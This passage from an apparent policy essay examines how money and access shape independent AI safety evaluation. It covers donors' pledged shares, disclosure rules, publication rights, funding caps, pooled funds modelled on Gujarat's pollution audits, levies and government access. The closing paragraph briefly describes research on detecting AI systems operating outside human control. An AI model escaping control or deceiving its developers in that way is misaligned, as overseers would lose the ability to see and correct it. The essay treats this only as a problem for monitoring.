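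Moskovitz's reply to Bass deserves more credit than his critics give it. Once a charity owns the shares, the donor can't take them back or spend the gains on himself. He has less reason to punish a grantee whose report lowers the share price, because he loses no money of his own. By that standard, Moskovitz and Tuna have gone further than Anthropic's founders, who have promised most of their shares but still own them.

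A donor who has pledged shares may still want them to rise so that the charity can do more good. One Anthropic employee, who had made a binding pledge to give away half his shares, wrote in an online discussion that pledged money was still a source of bias. He added that his own shares made little difference, because colleagues who wanted to support the same causes held vastly more. He thought his friends and workplace influenced his views much more than money did, and that Anthropic's commercial success hardly affected his decisions. Another participant replied that people often can't tell what is influencing them.

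Donors can sometimes give shares away and still keep power over the company. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic created a special class of shares that gives employees votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The Public Benefit Fund's shares, however, carry no votes.

A researcher whose salary comes from a foundation with 58 percent of its assets in one developer has a reason to want that developer to prosper, whether or not the donor would have kept the gains. That reason is weaker if the researcher's group has many funders or a multi-year grant already fixed in dollars. It disappears if the foundation sells the shares and invests the money more widely. Moskovitz and Tuna have not said publicly whether their nonprofit has sold any.

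## Rules for keeping money and judgement apart

A foundation can weaken a conflict of interest by selling its shares in an AI developer, but the groups it funds can't make it sell. Those groups can set rules for themselves, and developers, donors and governments can set others. The mildest rule requires researchers to say who paid them. The strictest give someone other than the developers control over both the payment and the choice of recipient. Stricter rules generally cost more, and most of them deal only with money, although developers can also influence research by deciding who gets access to their models.

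### Disclosure

Disclosure takes little effort. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) disclosed Google's support in its report on giving outsiders secure access to advanced AI, so readers can take that into account when they judge the advice. A disclosure rule prevents secret sponsorship, like OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath. But the sponsor can still choose the question and the researchers, and readers have to guess how much difference that made.

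The rule also has to cover the right ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman found several gaps in AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside testing. AEF-1 covers jobs that members of the evaluation team hold with the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not jobs they have recently left or hope to get. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

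One of the people who worked on METR's 2026 study of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could still correctly answer "No" to the AEF-1 question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures about the talks, so METR told readers more than the question required. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing them.

Disclosure may not be enough for some ties. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, as one of its embedded evaluators. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't stop Goodfire from assessing Anthropic's main competitor. Two American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product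 can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them. An AI evaluator could similarly let a specialist with a conflict explain the technical results but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

### A right to publish

A guaranteed right to publish stops a sponsor from burying a result, as long as the contract limits what the sponsor can cut. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would allow only a time-limited redaction process, which companies could use to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Evaluators could also speak directly to a company's board, where they could raise findings they weren't allowed to publish.

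The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the letter in September 2026. So did the leaders of several evaluators, which would get more work if developers followed the letter's advice. The signatories ask for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report, but they don't say who should provide the money.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed terms with OpenAI in November that meet part of this standard. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it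 or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Even when evaluators have a right to publish, developers can control what they see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security, and chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Transluce, another evaluator, can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. An evaluator could therefore publish everything it found and still miss the main problem because the developer had steered it elsewhere. Strong publication rights may even make this worse, since a company that can't block a report has more reason to restrict the evaluator's access.

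### Caps and refusals

A cap on any one payer's share of income makes it easier for a group to survive offending that payer, but it doesn't help if the payers all want the same thing. For example, ten donors who got rich from Anthropic shares could each provide a tenth of an evaluator's budget without breaking a 10 percent cap.

Caps on the share of income a group takes from any one donor are also expensive in a field with so few large donors. Suppose a group receives $2 million a year, $1.2 million of it from one donor, and adopts a cap of 25 percent. To keep the whole gift, it would have to raise its other income from $800,000 to $3.6 million. If it couldn't raise more, it could accept only about $267,000 from its main donor, and its budget would fall by almost half. It might do better to treat the cap as a long-term target and ask its main donor for a five-year grant, which the donor couldn't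 easily cut after a report it disliked.

Refusing developers' money is a simpler rule and easier for outsiders to check. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has refused corporate money since 2022. In 2021 Luke Stark, a professor at Western University in Ontario, turned down a $60,000 research award from Google to protest its treatment of two leaders of its AI ethics team. Research on policy and ethics needs little that only a developer can supply, so refusing costs these researchers money but needn't stop their work.

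METR also refuses developers' money. In September, AFP reported that METR was in talks to take part in Anthropic's embedded evaluations at its own expense, and that work has since begun. Donors such as the Packard Foundation are therefore helping to pay for checks on a company worth more than $1 trillion, and some of their money could otherwise have gone to groups that no company would fund. The main drawback of refusing money for work that needs doing is that a charity pays for it instead of the company that creates the risk.

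Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes a looser test, under which evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The company can still pay them. It also lists Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture arguably passes this test because it would easily survive without Anthropic's fees, but it fails the open letter's rule against other significant business.

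### Pooled funds

An evaluator paid from a pooled fund does not need to please any one company to win its next contract. But the contributors may still share an interest in lenient tests, and each controls access to its own models. Running the fund also takes time and money.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) outlines a fund that would pay for evaluations. Each leading developer would contribute perhaps 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million. The fund would select and pay the evaluators and reassign them to a different developer after a set period, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference.

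Koivula and Tlaie took their model from German industry. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system. Their cautionary example was Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

The plan's main weakness is that contributions are voluntary. If five developers each paid $30 million and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and the others might question paying for tests that a competitor had avoided. The sums are also modest by current standards. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture is at least four times as large per year as the highest contribution Koivula and Tlaie expected from any one company.

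Their example of independent management was the AI Safety Fund, whose manager was already closing down. A new pool would need rules about who could replace its manager.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying inspectors from a pool comes from pollution control. From 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat required some of its most polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

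In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories to join it and randomly assigned each of those an auditor. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

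Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. For 73 percent of factories, auditors had reported readings just below the limit, which would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5 percent.

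Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator mainly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so moderate polluters had little reason to clean up. Honest AI evaluations would probably have a similarly limited effect if nobody acted on them.

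The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that nobody needed an expensive experiment to show that independent auditors would do better. AI testing has a much better starting point. METR and SecureBio have published criticism of the companies they test, and there is no known case of an AI evaluator inventing results on the scale found in Gujarat. A similar reform there would have less false reporting to remove, so the 80 percent figure is a poor forecast of its effect.

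Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they couldn't measure how much the pool contributed. They doubted the pool would work alone, since a factory that still chose its auditor could keep looking for a lenient one. The same objection applies to an AI fund that pays evaluators but lets each developer pick its own.

They also warned that their results might not apply to other industries, and AI testing differs in several important ways. A second team can check a pollution reading about ten days later, but there is often no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe, so a fund couldn't easily pay evaluators for accuracy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing similar work in the first year, whereas AI evaluators are few and specialised. A random draw might send biologists to study whether a model is deceiving its developers. A fund could draw from a shortlist of qualified evaluators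 instead, but for some questions only one would qualify. Factories also risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, while AI developers can usually turn evaluators away.

Repeat checks may be the easiest part to copy. If an evaluator reports 50 results, five of them wrong, and a second team repeats ten chosen at random, those ten have a 69 percent chance of including at least one wrong result. But the second team would need the same access as the first, which only the developer could provide.

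### Levies and government funding

Gujarat made the new approach permanent in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories in certain industries must pay a fixed price for the audit. A factory can't reduce its bill by finding a friendlier auditor or refusing to take part. J-PAL gives no figures for how truthful the reports have been since then.

A compulsory levy on AI developers would fix the main weakness of a voluntary pool, because a company couldn't stop paying after a bad report. Developers could still lobby over the rate and over who runs the fund. Legislators would also have to choose what to tax. If they used Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05 percent of capital spending, a company that spent $100 billion on its own data centres would pay $50 million, but one that rented most of its computing might pay very little. A levy on total spending on computing would be harder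 to avoid.

Governments can also pay for evaluations from general taxation, or carry them out themselves. This removes developers' control over the money, and governments are the only funders that can pass a law requiring access. But it exposes evaluators to politics, because a minister trying to attract AI investment may not welcome an alarming report and can cut the evaluator's budget. Governments are also often slow to hire and may struggle to match developers' salaries.

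The European Union has gone furthest towards compulsory access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The law covers access through the interfaces customers use and other technical means, including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules would specify that these means include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers it runs on and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The institute welcomed this partly because clearer rules would reduce the risk of long court battles. With that access, the Commission's experts would depend much less on a developer's goodwill than METR does.

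The United States has so far relied on companies' promises. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that it isn't clear how the evaluators should be funded or how much access they will get. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". For now, each company can decide on both funding and access for itself.

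### Applying the rules to three groups

A general ban on taking developers' money would barely affect some researchers but would end the work of others. The table compares how the seven rules would affect a theory group that needs only salaries, an academic laboratory that needs computing power, and an evaluator that needs access to unreleased models.

| Rule | Theory group | Academic laboratory | Evaluator |
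|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Easy | Has to cover free credits | Has to cover access, job talks and donors' shares |
| Right to publish | Seldom in doubt | Matters if a company supplies data or models | Essential |
| Cap on one payer | Hard to meet with so few donors | Has to count free credits | Doesn't affect access |
| Refusing developers' money | Cheap | May stop experiments | Doesn't affect access |
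| Pooled fund | Another source of salaries | Can share out computing | Works best if the fund also picks the evaluator |
| Compulsory levy | Steadier than a voluntary pool | Steadier than a voluntary pool | Works best if the law also requires access |
| Government funding | Depends on possibly sceptical reviewers | Can provide shared computers | Can come with a legal right of access |

Suppose five theorists need $1 million a year, nearly all of it for salaries. Foundation money would pay those salaries just as well as OpenAI's, so if a foundation will fund them, they can refuse developers' money without changing their research. Their greater risk is depending on that foundation. Long grants and a second donor would protect their independence more than a strict conflict-of-interest policy aimed at companies they rarely deal with.

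The laboratory has a harder choice. Its university pays the professor, but its experiments may need $200,000 worth of computing a year, far more than the $1,000 in credits that developers usually offer. If it turns down a large corporate award, its doctoral students may have nothing to run their experiments on. It could accept credits through a pooled fund, so that the supplier doesn't choose who gets them. It could also work on open-weight models, which would let it change suppliers. It should count the credits as income. If it receives $200,000 in credits from one company and $300,000 in research grants from elsewhere, it gets 40 percent of its support from that company, even if its accounts show no corporate donations.

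An evaluator can find other funding, but only the developer can give it access to unreleased models, so refusing the developer's money makes it only partly independent. Even with a levy, the developer would control access unless the law also gave evaluators a right to it. Without such a law, an evaluator can publish the terms of its access before it starts work, including how many days it will have and who chooses the employees it interviews. Outsiders could then see whether a developer offered worse terms after a critical report.

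Some monitoring doesn't need a developer's permission. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They recommend looking for evidence in sources such as conversations that users have posted online and public records of internet infrastructure. None of their three preferred methods requires help from the leading developers, and they consider lasting funding from outside the industry the most useful structural step. An organisation that worked this way could refuse both money and access from developers. However, the methods are untested against a confirmed case, and they would reveal little about a model that its developer had not released.
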